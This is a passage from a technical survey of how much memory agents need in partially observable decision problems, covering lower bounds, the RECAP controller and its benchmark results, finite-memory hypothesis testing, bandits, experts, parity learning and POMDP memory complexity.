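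Counting gives a better bound than Fano's inequality here because it uses the number of memory states, not just the amount of information in memory. Consider a memory with eight states that holds the true position with probability 0.63 and otherwise holds one of the other seven positions at random. It carries one bit of information about the position, and an agent that trusts it is wrong with probability 0.37, the lowest error Fano's inequality allows. A memory with two states can also carry one bit, but it allows only two guesses per reading, so the agent is wrong at least three quarters of the time.

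Counting also works when some labels are more likely than others. The probability of error is then at least one minus the combined probability of the 2^B most likely labels. Kutay and colleagues use Fano's inequality for the general theorem, but note that sharper inequalities can replace it.

### Where the lower bound is weak

With only two labels, H is at most 1, so the theorem's bound is zero for every B. The bound is therefore uninformative for the corridor, where counting gives the exact loss.

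The number of labels also cannot exceed the number of actions, since each label needs its own correct action. Counting gives a positive bound only if there are more actions than memory states, and the theorem does so only if there are more than twice as many. This is a serious limitation for tasks with few actions. The query task from the previous section requires n bits of memory, but the agent has only two answers, so the theorem's bound is zero. The theorem lets the agent summarize its whole history afresh at each step, including the current observation, but a real agent must decide what to store before it sees the query.

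*The Price of Relearning* (2026) gives a bound that does apply to the query task. If an agent summarizes n independent random signs in B bits, at least n − B bits of uncertainty about the signs remain, or an average of at least 1 − B/n per sign. The average error probability p then satisfies h(p) ≥ 1 − B/n, where h is the binary entropy function. For n = 10 and B = 7, the average error is at least 5 percent. An agent that stores seven signs and guesses the other three has an average error of 15 percent, so the lowest achievable average error is between 5 and 15 percent.

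Another weakness is that the probability of the critical event depends on the controller. A lower bound on D(B) has to use whichever controller makes the bound smallest, and an agent with little memory may do best by avoiding situations that require memory. Suppose the corridor begins with a fork, where one branch leads to the sign and the junction, and the other gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the episode. Ignoring discounting, a memoryless agent should take the 0.6, because guessing at the junction yields only 0.5 on average. It loses 0.4 compared with an agent that can remember the sign. But it never reaches the junction, so a witness there gives a bound of zero. A witness at the fork doesn't help either, because all agents have the same belief at that point. The method therefore misses the whole loss. The tracking task doesn't have this problem, because the agent's guesses affect neither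 the target nor the observations.

The bound also depends on the choice of witness. Any valid witness gives a valid bound, but checking the margin requires information about Q*, which is usually hard to compute. Even a natural witness may cover only part of the loss. For example, in a more general version of the tracking task, each reading after the first is blank with some probability, and the witness applies only if every reading since the last beacon has been intact. If one reading in ten is blank and the other settings are unchanged, the lower bound for two bits falls from 3.6 to 2.4. The controller that stores remainders is guaranteed to lose at most 5.0, so D(2) could be anywhere from 2.4 to 5.0.

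In another example from Kutay and colleagues, the agent must identify which of K sources is producing a stream of noisy bits. The bound is positive only when K is more than four times the number of memory states and the agent has seen enough bits to distinguish the sources. With 16 sources and one bit of memory, seeing enough bits takes more than 3,700 steps without a change of source. At γ = 0.99, discounting alone reduces the bound to less than 10^-16.

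The controllers have a clock that does not count toward B. The lower bound still holds for agents without a clock, but it may be far below their actual loss, as in the corridor whose junction looks like the rest of it. Fox finds that the best policy under an information limit can be periodic, and suggests that the clock signal may need an information limit too.

### Building a controller with RECAP

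Kutay and colleagues also propose a method for building controllers, called RECAP, which provides upper bounds on D(B). The controller has a codebook of at most 2^B beliefs, and its memory holds the number of one entry. At each step, the controller

1. looks up the stored belief and updates it with the new observation by Bayes' rule;
2. uses a planner to choose an action for the updated belief;
3. predicts the belief for the next step, before the next observation;
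4. stores the number of the codebook entry closest to this prediction.

Before each update, the controller mixes the stored belief with a small share δ of a distribution that gives every state a positive probability. This avoids dividing by zero in Bayes' rule when the controller receives an observation that the stored belief had ruled out.

RECAP chooses the codebook by collecting 256 candidate beliefs from simulated runs, then swapping entries in and out to improve a score. The score penalizes the distance from the candidates to their nearest entries, the same distance after one more step, and the value lost by choosing actions for the codebook entry instead of the actual belief. The last penalty has the largest weight. It reflects the idea behind decision witnesses, that merging two beliefs is harmful only if they require different actions.

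The paper proves an upper bound on the loss of a RECAP controller, with several sources of error:

- the planner looks only a limited number of steps ahead;
- mixing in the extra distribution distorts the Bayesian update;
- the codebook may not contain the initial belief;
- rounding to the nearest entry adds an error at every step;
- the Bayesian update can magnify errors already in the stored belief.

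The bound requires γΛ < 1, where γ is the discount factor and Λ is the largest factor by which an update can magnify an error. Λ equals 2(1 − δ)/δ divided by the probability of the rarest observation under the extra distribution. The experiments used δ = 0.02, which makes Λ at least 98, so the guarantee would require a discount factor of about 0.01 or less. A version of the theorem without mixing requires a discount factor below one half. The experiments also used a different planner from the one in the theorem. The evidence for the tested controllers therefore comes from simulation. "Conditions under which a short record is enough" covers guarantees for window policies.

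### What the benchmark results establish

Kutay and colleagues compared RECAP with five other ways of choosing a codebook and a window policy on 11 small POMDPs. All the methods had the same memory limit and planner. The table gives the average discounted return over 3,000 episodes. The last column gives the return for the planner with the exact belief and no memory limit.

| Task | Hidden states | Bits | RECAP | Best other codebook | Window | Exact belief |
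|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paint | 4 | 2 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 0.41 | 3.30 |
| marking | 9 | 2 | 2.73 | 2.58 | 2.56 | 2.75 |
| saci_s12 | 12 | 2 | 14.65 | 14.65 | −4.22 | 14.65 |
| line4_2goals | 4 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| shuttle | 8 | 3 | 32.94 | 28.23 | 0.00 | 32.94 |
| network | 7 | 3 | 272.62 | 275.60 | −108.57 | 290.10 |
| 1d_noisy | 4 | 3 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| query_s2 | 9 | 3 | 355.80 | 355.43 | 247.24 | 356.43 |
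| mini_hall2 | 13 | 4 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.19 | 2.72 |
| 4x4 | 16 | 4 | 3.71 | 1.48 | 0.61 | 3.73 |
| 4x5x2 | 39 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.08 |

RECAP had the best return, or tied for it, on nine tasks. With three bits, it matched the exact belief's return in shuttle, where a spacecraft has to dock at stations it cannot always tell apart. With four bits, it came within 0.02 of the exact belief's return in 4x4, a grid where the agent can recognize only the goal.

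Results like these show that a certain amount of memory is enough to match the reference planner, which is itself approximate, but they don't show that less memory would not be enough. For example, eight memory states are enough for shuttle, but four might be too.

A poor result does not show that more memory is necessary either. On 4x4, RECAP earned 3.71 with 16 memory states, while the best of the other six methods earned only 1.48. Without RECAP's result, 16 states could have seemed far too few. On 1d_noisy, RECAP fell short of the exact belief, but another codebook of the same size matched it.

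On 4x5x2, a two-level grid with ambiguous landmarks, RECAP earned 71 percent less than the exact belief. Here too, 16 memory states may be too few, or RECAP may have missed a better controller of that size. Decision witnesses cannot settle which, because the task has four actions. A witness therefore has at most four labels, which 16 memory states can distinguish. The same limit applies to ten of the 11 tasks, which have no more actions than the tested controllers have memory states. The exception is saci_s12, where RECAP already matches the exact belief. Proving that an agent must keep particular histories apart takes further assumptions, which "Inferring internal structure from good performance" covers.

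### Memory as a communication channel

Earlier researchers used information theory to study limits on both sensing and memory. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) uses a generalized form of Fano's inequality to bound the reward a robot can earn with given sensors. This bound applies to V*, the value with full memory. Limited memory causes a further loss, D(B), so an agent's total shortfall compared with one that sees the true state is the loss from limited sensing plus D(B).

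Fox and Tishby (2012), in *Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs*, limited both sensing and memory in a model where actions incur costs but do not affect the world. One channel carries information from the old memory state to the new one, and another from the current observation into memory. Each can carry only a limited average number of bits per step. In a simulation with two hidden states, the state stayed the same with probability 0.8 at each step, and the observation was correct with probability 0.8. An agent with less sensing capacity could keep the same error rate by using more memory capacity, and vice versa.

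For a single step, the lowest achievable cost is provably a convex function of the two rates. Each additional bit of capacity therefore helps no more than the previous one, whereas in the tracking task each additional bit helps more than the previous one. The difference arises because a rate limit restricts the average amount of information but not the number of memory states, so the eight-state memory that carries one bit would satisfy a one-bit limit.

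In *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part II*, Fox and Tishby (2016) describe memory as a channel from a controller's past internal state to its future internal state. A memory of r bits can carry at most r bits of information per step, so the lowest cost under that limit is a lower bound on the cost with r bits of memory. They note that such bounds are generally not tight for memories with finitely many states. The bounds are also hard to compute over many steps, because the algorithm from the 2012 paper is only guaranteed to find a local optimum. The cost there may be higher than the true minimum, so it is not a valid lower bound.

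The 2016 paper considers linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, where a channel with Gaussian noise can achieve the information rate exactly. The solution for linear controllers splits the controller's estimate of the state into independent components and compares each component's value for control with a threshold set by the penalty on information. The controller discards every component below the threshold. It keeps half the variance of a component whose value is twice the threshold, and a larger share of more valuable components.

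## Memory needed to weigh noisy evidence

In the corridor, the agent learns which way to turn from a single look at the sign. In many other tasks, the agent has to combine many weak observations, none of which is decisive. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4, and both cases are equally likely at the start. An agent watches the tosses one at a time and has to say whether the coin favors heads or tails.

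With unlimited memory, the agent can store the number of heads minus the number of tails. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so this difference determines the belief. A guess based on 101 tosses is wrong about 2 percent of the time, and the error rate approaches zero as the tosses continue. But the difference can grow without limit, so no finite memory can always hold it.

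### The lowest error with m memory states

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found exactly how small the error can be when the agent has m memory states. After each observation, the agent updates its memory state and then names a hypothesis based on that state alone. The error is the long-run probability of naming the wrong hypothesis. The update rule may use random choices but may not change over time. Observations and random choices therefore don't count toward the memory limit, but keeping track of time does.

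The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Let γ be the largest such ratio divided by the smallest. If the hypotheses have prior probabilities π₀ and π₁, the lowest error is

P* = (2√(π₀π₁γ^(m−1)) − 1) / (γ^(m−1) − 1).

The formula applies when γ^(m−1) is at least both π₀/π₁ and π₁/π₀. Otherwise the memory is too small to outweigh the prior, and the agent should always name the hypothesis with the higher prior. With equal priors, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + γ^((m−1)/2)).

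For the coin, heads has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and tails has 2/3, so γ is 2.25 and the lowest error is 1/(1 + 1.5^(m−1)). The table compares this limit with two simple deterministic rules. One is a counter that moves up a state after heads and down after tails, and stops at either end. The other stores the most recent tosses and decides by majority.

| Memory states | Lowest possible error | Simple counter | Most recent tosses |
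|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 30.8% | 40% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 16.5% | 35.2% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 3.8% | 35.2% |

Hypotheses that are closer together require more states to tell apart. Nine states bring the error below 5 percent for this coin, but a coin whose heads probability is either 0.51 or 0.49 requires 75.

The proof of the lower bound compares how often the agent occupies each memory state under the two hypotheses. The ratio of these two frequencies measures how strongly the state favors one hypothesis. When the states are sorted by this ratio, the ratios of neighboring states differ by a factor of at most γ, so those of the first and last states differ by a factor of at most γ^(m−1). For the coin with four states, γ^(m−1) is 11.4. At best, one end state then gives odds of 3.4 to 1 for heads and the other gives the same odds for tails. An agent that acts on these odds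 is wrong 23 percent of the time.

### A counter with rare exits

To approach this limit, the agent must spend nearly all its time in the two end states, where the evidence is strongest, but with the simple counter it does not. With four states and a coin that favors heads, the agent occupies each state 1.5 times as often as the one below it, so the relative frequencies are 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375. The agent is wrong in the lower two states, where it spends 31 percent of its time.

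Hellman and Cover's machine differs from the counter only at the end states. When a toss points away from an end state, the machine leaves that state with a small probability δ and otherwise stays. This multiplies the relative frequency of both end states by 1/δ. With δ = 0.01, the frequencies become 100, 1.5, 2.25 and 337.5, and the error falls to 23.0 percent. A smaller positive δ always brings the error closer to the limit of 22.9 percent, so there is no best machine. With δ = 0, the machine would stay forever in the first end state it reached, and starting from a middle state, it would be wrong 37 percent of the time.

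The rare exits make the machine slow to correct a mistake. With δ = 0.01, it takes an average of 167 tosses to leave the wrong end state, and longer as δ shrinks. The formula doesn't account for this delay. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, who survey the field in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), know of no nontrivial problem for which the tradeoff between memory and number of observations has been completely described.

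Rare exits can also be a disadvantage when the hidden state changes over time, because old evidence becomes misleading. *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory* (Monte and Said, 2010) shows that the best symmetric rule may then be deterministic. The section "Conditions under which a short record is enough" covers when old evidence stops influencing beliefs.

When there are more than two possible observations, the machine changes state only on the most informative ones. If a sensor adds Gaussian noise to a signal of +1 or −1, extreme readings can have arbitrarily large likelihood ratios. Two memory states are then enough to make the error as small as desired, because the machine can wait for a reading extreme enough that its sign is almost certainly correct. The memory requirement therefore depends on the strongest evidence an observation can provide rather than on how informative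 a typical observation is.

### Deterministic machines

A deterministic machine can get rare events only from its observations. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, point out that every transition such a machine can make is at least as probable as the rarest observation, which has probability 0.4 for the coin. The machine can wait for a rarer event, such as a long run of heads, but it needs extra memory states to recognize the run.

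For the 0.6/0.4 coin, these extra states add less than one bit of memory. A formula in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) gives the simple counter with an even number of states m an error of 1/(1 + 1.5^(m/2)). The counter therefore matches the limit for m states if it has 2(m − 1) states, which is fewer than twice as many. Hellman also proves that in any problem of this kind, deterministic rules need at most a constant number of extra bits, however large the memory.

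The constant depends on the problem, though, and has no upper limit. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) shows that for any m there are problems in which a randomized machine with two states makes almost no errors, while every deterministic machine with m states does little better than guessing.

The best deterministic machine is still unknown, even for a coin. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) lists the best results so far. For the 0.6/0.4 coin, the best deterministic machine it describes reduces the error by about 27 percent for each additional state when the memory is large. The reduction is 18 percent for the simple counter and 33 percent for Hellman and Cover's randomized machine.

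Managoli and Prabhakaran also consider an adversary who can see the agent's memory state and choose the probabilities for each observation from a given set. They find the lowest error to within one memory state. If the adversary can set the heads probability anywhere from 0.6 to 1 in one case, and from 0 to 0.4 in the other, the lowest error is the same as for the fixed coin, so the agent does not need more memory to handle the varying bias.

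### What a free clock changes

The limit no longer applies if the agent has a clock that doesn't count as memory. Berg and colleagues describe a method by Cover whose error goes to zero with only four memory states. The agent uses the clock to divide the tosses into blocks, and alternately tests for a block of all heads and a block of all tails. One bit records whether the current run is unbroken. The other bit holds the agent's current guess, which changes only when a block passes its test.

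The blocks have to grow at the right rate. For the 0.6/0.4 coin, let the i-th block of each kind be about log₂ i long. If the coin favors heads, the i-th heads block passes with probability about i^−0.74 and the i-th tails block with probability about i^−1.32. The sum of these probabilities is infinite for heads blocks but finite for tails blocks, so heads blocks keep passing forever, while tails blocks eventually stop and the guess is correct from then on.

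Koplowitz later showed that three states are enough. Therefore, any bound that also covers agents with a free clock, such as the one by Kutay and colleagues, cannot give a positive long-run error for this task with three or more states. An agent that must keep its own clock for n steps needs about log₂ n bits to do so.

### Choosing between two coins

In the two-armed bandit problem, the agent's choices also determine what it observes. There are two coins with known biases, but the agent does not know which is which. It chooses a coin for each toss and tries to use the better one as often as possible. Cover and Hellman (1970), in *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem with Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, prove that with m memory states, the long-run share of tosses that use the better coin is at most

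ℓ^(m−1) / (ℓ^(m−1) + 1),

where ℓ is the largest likelihood ratio that a single toss can provide. The memory holds one of m values. As in the testing problem, randomness and time are free but a clock is not.

If the two coins land heads with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, tails is the more informative outcome. It is twice as likely with the worse coin, so ℓ = 2. An agent with four memory states can then use the better coin for at most 8/9 of its tosses, so it averages at least 0.011 fewer heads per toss than an agent that always uses the better coin.

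If two coins land heads with probabilities of 0.501 and 0.5, an agent with 500 memory states can toss the better coin at most 73 percent of the time. At that rate, it loses only about 0.0003 heads per toss compared with always tossing the better coin. Identifying the better option can therefore require a lot of memory even when choosing the worse one reduces reward very little.

The machine that approaches the bound again moves along a line of states. In the middle states, it tosses either coin with equal probability. In each end state, it nearly always tosses the coin assigned to that state and tries the other with a small probability. The choice of coin is now random, while the memory update is deterministic. Because the machine spends almost all its time in the end states, it can use the middle states for testing without losing reward. Its share of wrong choices is as low as the error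 of an agent whose only task is to identify the better coin.

Two coins also provide better evidence than one. With four states, an agent that has a single coin with heads probability 0.9 or 0.8 can reduce its error only to 22.9 percent, compared with 11.1 percent when it can toss both coins. Cover and Hellman note that if the agent also has a clock that doesn't count toward its memory, four states are enough to raise the share of tosses with the better coin to one.

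### How the form of memory affects training

*How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP* (Geiger, Eloy and Wyart, 2021) compares two forms of memory on a similar task. Each arm gives a reward of +1 or −1, and the probability of +1 is (1 + μ)/2 for one arm and (1 − μ)/2 for the other. After each step, the task restarts with a small probability r, which is equivalent to discounting.

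One type of agent had M memory states that it could update freely, and it also saw its last action and reward. The other type, a window policy, saw only its last m actions and rewards. An agent can distinguish 4M situations with free memory and 4^m with the window.

For free memory, the researchers analyze a policy that keeps playing the same arm and stores its confidence in that arm. Confidence rises after a reward of +1 and falls after −1, and the agent switches arms if it gets −1 at the lowest level. At the highest level, confidence falls only with a small exit probability, whose best value depends on how long the task lasts. With μ = 0.1 and restarts every 10,000 steps on average, the best value is about 1.4 percent when M is large.

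The window policy can do much better than its window length suggests, because the agent can store information in its own actions. Most of the time, it repeats the oldest action in its window. With a window of four steps, the pattern AABB then repeats as AABBAABB and so on, and different patterns can represent different levels of confidence. The agent changes one action in the pattern only when all the rewards in the window support the same conclusion.

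For μ = 0.1, a guess based on three rewards alone would be wrong 43 percent of the time. With a three-step window, the repeating policy plays the worse arm only 14 percent of the time in the limit of rare restarts. Free memory with the same total of 64 distinguishable situations reduces this to 0.2 percent. For longer windows, the repeating policy's error falls exponentially in 2^m, though this depends on a conjecture about how the patterns can be ordered.

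Training reversed this ranking. When Geiger and colleagues improved random policies by gradient ascent, the window agents did better than the agents with free memory, which ended up far from their best policy. The free-memory agents improved when their starting policy moved only between neighboring memory states, and improved again when it also tended to repeat the last arm. Even then, training reached the best policy only if it started close to it. Since free memory can represent every window policy, its worse results came from the search rather than from a lack of capacity.

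### Following the best of many experts

Prediction with expert advice extends the problem to many options. On each of T days, an algorithm chooses one of n experts to follow and then sees how much every expert lost that day. In online learning, the algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert. Standard methods store a running total for each expert, as *Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts* (2023) notes, so their memory grows in proportion to n. In return, their regret is only about √(T log n).

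*Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (Srinivas, Woodruff, Xu and Zhou, 2022) proved the first lower bound for smaller memories. With n experts and T days, an average regret of δ per day requires memory of at least order n/(δ²T), so more days reduce the requirement. Equivalently, an algorithm with memory S has a total regret of at least order √(nT/S). The bound holds even when each day's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. With a million experts and 10,000 days, an average regret of 0.1 requires memory of order 10,000, and an average regret of 0.01 requires memory of order one million.

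Algorithms that nearly match this bound came later. The 2022 paper's own methods used little memory only if the days came in random order or the best expert made few mistakes. *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (also 2022) gave the first algorithm for arbitrary loss sequences in which memory grows more slowly than n and regret more slowly than T. *Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts* then reduced the regret to about T^(1/(1+δ)) with memory n^δ, where δ, now a number between 0 and 1, sets the memory size.

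*Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) gives the current result. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) reports that the 2023 algorithm has a regret of about √(nT) for n experts over T days, with memory that grows only as a power of a logarithm. This regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With a million experts and 100 million days, the average regret is about 0.1 per day, compared with about 0.0004 for an algorithm that tracks every expert. With only 10,000 days, √(nT) is larger than T, the maximum possible regret, so the bound guarantees nothing.

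The problem can be harder when an adaptive adversary sets the losses in response to the algorithm. *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* proves that against a strong adaptive adversary, no algorithm with memory growing more slowly than n can keep its regret growing more slowly than T. The proof does not rule out success against weaker adaptive adversaries.

### Learning a parity

Accumulating evidence can require a lot of memory even when the observations contain no noise. In parity learning, the learner has to find a hidden string of n bits. Each sample contains a random set of positions and one more bit, which is 1 if the hidden string has an odd number of 1s at those positions.

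Each sample is a linear equation in the n hidden bits. A learner that stores about n + 1 equations can usually solve them by Gaussian elimination, and *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) gives the memory required as (n + 1)² bits. A learner can also use little more than n bits if it waits for samples that select a single position, since each of these reveals one hidden bit directly. But any particular such sample appears with probability 2^−n, so the wait is exponentially long.

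Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs an exponential number of samples. Berg and colleagues give this number as at least 2^(n/25). For n = 1,000, Gaussian elimination takes about 1,000 samples and a million bits of memory. A learner with fewer than 40,000 bits needs at least 2^40 samples, or about a trillion.

The theorem places no limit on computation and lets the learner's rules change at every step, which gives the learner a clock. The bound therefore holds without the restriction to fixed rules that Hellman and Cover's result needs. It also shows that learning can take more memory than using what was learned, since the finished answer takes only 1,000 bits.

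Later work extended the tradeoff to many other problems. Berg and colleagues report versions for hidden strings with few 1s and for a broad class of learning problems, and *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* covers low-degree polynomials. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) considers labels that are correct with probability 1/2 + ε. With such labels, the memory threshold rises to order n²/ε, so less reliable evidence requires more memory.

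Raz's theorem assumes that the learner sees each sample once. Garg, Raz and Tal showed that a learner that can go through the same samples twice still needs about 2^√n of them when its memory is well below n^1.5 bits. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) strengthens this to tight bounds for any constant number of passes.

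## How memory needs grow with the size of the environment

The bounds so far each apply to a particular kind of task. Researchers who verify software and control systems have asked a more general question: if we know only how many hidden states an environment has, how much memory could an agent need in the worst case? They usually replace the sum of rewards with a yes-or-no condition on an endless run:

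- reaching a goal at least once;
- staying in a set of safe states forever;
- visiting a goal infinitely often, known as a Büchi objective;
- leaving the safe states only finitely often, known as a coBüchi objective.

An agent may have to meet the condition with probability one, or only with positive probability. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) works out how much memory is needed for every combination of condition and probability requirement. The table shows how the number of memory states grows with the number of hidden states, for controllers that have no clock outside their memory.

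| Objective | Positive probability, deterministic | Positive probability, random choices allowed | Probability one, with or without random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | Linear | Memoryless | Exponential |
| Stay safe forever | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential |
| Visit a goal infinitely often | No bound | No bound | Exponential |
| Leave safety only finitely often | Exponential | Exponential | No bound |

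"Exponential" means that some environments require exponential memory and that this much is enough whenever success is possible. "No bound" means that in some environments only a policy with infinite memory succeeds.

An agent needs no memory to reach a goal with positive probability. If some sequence of actions can lead to the goal, an agent that picks every action with equal probability will sometimes produce that sequence. This is a weak requirement because the probability can be very small. Suppose a door opens only if the agent waits 19 times and then pushes, and locks for good if it pushes earlier or later. A deterministic agent needs 20 memory states to count the steps. A memoryless agent does best by pushing with probability 1/20 at each step, which opens the door 1.9 percent of the time.

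### Counting on several cycles at once

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger show that success with probability one can require exponential memory, using cycles whose lengths are different prime numbers. In a slightly simplified version, the agent starts at the first position of a randomly chosen cycle. All positions look the same, so it never learns which cycle it is on. One action, "tick", moves it to the next position. The other, "press", leads to the goal from the last position and to a dead end from any other.

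An environment with cycles of lengths 2, 3, 5 and 7 has only 17 positions, but the four cycles together have 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 joint phases. To be certain of success, the agent must press when it would be at the last position whichever cycle it is on. This first happens at step 210, so the agent has to tick 209 times and then press.

A controller with fewer than 210 memory states cannot do this. During the 210 steps that end with a press at the right moment, it must be in some memory state at least twice. Since the observations never change, the controller could also have skipped the steps between the two occurrences and pressed between 1 and 209 steps too early. At that moment at least one cycle is not at its last position, so the controller fails with positive probability. The argument also applies to controllers that make random choices.

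The first ten primes give 129 positions and about 6.5 billion joint phases. Measured in bits, the memory needed grows more slowly, from 8 bits for four cycles to 33 bits for ten. The upper bound also grows more slowly in bits. For the first three objectives, an agent that must succeed with probability one can choose its actions using only the belief support, the set of hidden states still possible given the history. An environment with n hidden states has fewer than 2^n supports, so n bits are enough.

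Much of the memory here is needed only because the controller must succeed with certainty. A controller with 30 states can press at step 30, which is right for the cycles of lengths 2, 3 and 5, so it succeeds three times in four. Deterministic controllers with 31 to 209 states do no better. Access to a clock that didn't count as memory would also remove the need for memory, because the right action depends only on the time.

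### Staying safe forever

A clock cannot replace memory in the construction for safety either. After each move on a cycle, the agent returns with probability one half to a visible starting point, which sends it to a new random cycle. The agent has one button for each cycle. Every button moves it forward, except that the button for its current cycle is fatal at that cycle's last position. A reset button takes the agent back to the start from the last position of any cycle and is fatal everywhere else.

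Suppose the cycles again have lengths 2, 3, 5 and 7. At the sixth step since the last restart, the buttons for 2 and 3 could be fatal, so the agent should use one of the others. At step 30 only the button for 7 is safe, and at step 210 only the reset button is. The agent therefore has to count steps since the last restart, and it cannot read that count from a clock showing the total time.

A controller with too few memory states to do this runs some fixed risk of a fatal mistake after every restart. Restarts continue for as long as the agent survives, so its probability of staying safe forever is zero.

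But the risk can be extremely small. An agent that counts correctly only up to 100 can fail only if it makes 100 moves without a restart, which happens with probability below 10^-30. Under the theorem, this agent counts as a complete failure, although in practice it would keep working for longer than any real machine lasts.

### When the set of possible states is not enough

Tracking the belief support is not always enough. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) gives an example with six states that look alike. The agent is equally likely to start in each, and must visit Y and Y′ only finitely often.

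| Current state | Next state after action a | Next state after action b |
|---|---|---|
| X | X′ | Y |
| X′ | Y′ | X |
| Z | Y | Z′ |
| Z′ | Z | Y′ |
| Y | X or Z, equally likely | X or Z, equally likely |
| Y′ | X′ or Z′, equally likely | X′ or Z′, equally likely |

Either action can lead into any of the six states, so the belief support always contains all six. A policy that uses only the support must behave the same way at every step. It can always choose a, always choose b, or pick between them with fixed probabilities. All of these policies keep returning to Y and Y′ forever.

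An agent with two memory states can succeed by alternating a and b. If it takes a in X, it then alternates between X′ and X forever. If it takes b in Z, it enters a similar loop between Z and Z′. Each visit to Y or Y′ gives the agent an even chance of entering one of the two loops, so it makes only 4/3 such visits on average.

The paper describes this result as showing that "belief-based" strategies are not sufficient. It defines a belief as the set of possible states, without their probabilities, so the result does not contradict the theorem that the full distribution is sufficient for maximizing expected discounted reward. In this example, the full distribution contains the information that the set lacks. After a first action a, X′ and Z have probability 1/4 each, while X and Z′ have 1/12 each. Action b is safe in X′ and Z, so the probabilities favor b next, although the set of possible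 states is unchanged.

Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol also prove that if any finite controller meets such an objective with probability one, then some controller with at most 2^(6n) memory states does, where n is the number of hidden states. The example has n = 7, counting a separate starting state, so the bound is 2^42, or about 4.4 trillion memory states, for a task that needs two. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, prove similar results for agents that must achieve the highest possible long-run average reward with probability one. There, too, the support can be insufficient, and if any finite number of memory states is enough, an exponential number is.

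### Long-run average reward

Exponential bounds of this kind are not available for the ordinary problem of maximizing expected long-run average reward. The long-run average is the limit of the average reward over the first n steps, or the lower limit if that average keeps fluctuating. *Finite-memory strategies in POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) proves that for every environment and every error ε > 0, some finite controller comes within ε of the best achievable value.

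A similar result is easy to prove when the objective is to reach a goal. As *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) explains, the agent can imitate a nearly optimal policy for a large number of steps and then act arbitrarily, because a good policy rarely reaches the goal for the first time after a very long delay. This approach doesn't work for a long-run average, which depends entirely on what happens after those steps, however many there are.

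Window policies can fall short no matter how long the window is. In an example from the 2019 paper, the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and an initial signal identifies the room. A lamp flashes at random in both rooms. In the first room, the agent must choose action b once after every flash and action a otherwise. In the second, it must always choose a. It earns 1 per step until it breaks the rule for its room, and nothing after that.

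An agent with one bit of memory can remember the room and earn an average of 1. Under a window policy, the initial signal eventually drops out of the window, and the agent then sees only a's and no flash except at the very end. This window can occur in either room, but the agent must choose b in one and a in the other. Every window policy therefore averages at most 1/2.

The memory required can also grow without any increase in the number of states, actions or observations. Suppose a hidden state is "up" or "down" with equal probability and never changes. At each step, the agent either guesses the state, which earns 1 if correct but reveals nothing, or listens, which earns nothing but produces one of two signals. The signals are equally likely if the state is "up", and have probabilities 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε if it is "down". For any ε > 0, an agent with unlimited memory can listen until it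 is almost sure and then guess forever, so the best average reward per step is 1. If ε = 0, the signals carry no information and the best average is 1/2.

A finite controller cannot fully exploit a tiny difference between the signals. According to an inequality in the paper, changing the transition and signal probabilities by a relative amount d changes the average reward of a controller with M memory states by at most 4KSMd, where K is the number of hidden states and S the number of signals. In this example, K = S = 2 and d is about 2ε. A controller with an average reward of 0.9 earns at least 0.4 more than it would with ε = 0, so M must be at least about 0.4/(32ε), which is 12,500 memory states for ε = 10^-6.

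### Why no computable bound exists

Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto show that no computable function can take the allowed error and the full description of an environment, including its probabilities, and return a number of memory states that is always enough.

The argument starts from an earlier result about a decision problem. We are given an environment, a number x and an error ε, and told that the best average reward is either above x + ε or below x − ε. No algorithm can always determine which, even for environments without informative observations.

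A program can search through all finite controllers in order of size for one whose average reward exceeds x + ε. Once a controller is fixed, the environment and the controller's memory together form a finite Markov chain, so the program can compute the controller's average reward exactly. If the best value is above x + ε, some finite controller also exceeds x + ε, and the program eventually finds it. If the best value is below x − ε, the program searches forever.

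If there were a computable bound on memory, the program could stop after checking every controller up to that size. If none succeeded, the best value would be below x − ε. The program would then solve a problem that no algorithm can solve, so no computable bound exists.

For any environment and allowed error, the smallest sufficient number of memory states is finite, but no general method can compute an upper limit on it. Even if a search through all controllers with up to a million states finds none that earns more than 0.6, a slightly larger controller might earn 0.9, unless some special property of the environment rules this out.

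### Objectives that reward ever longer waits

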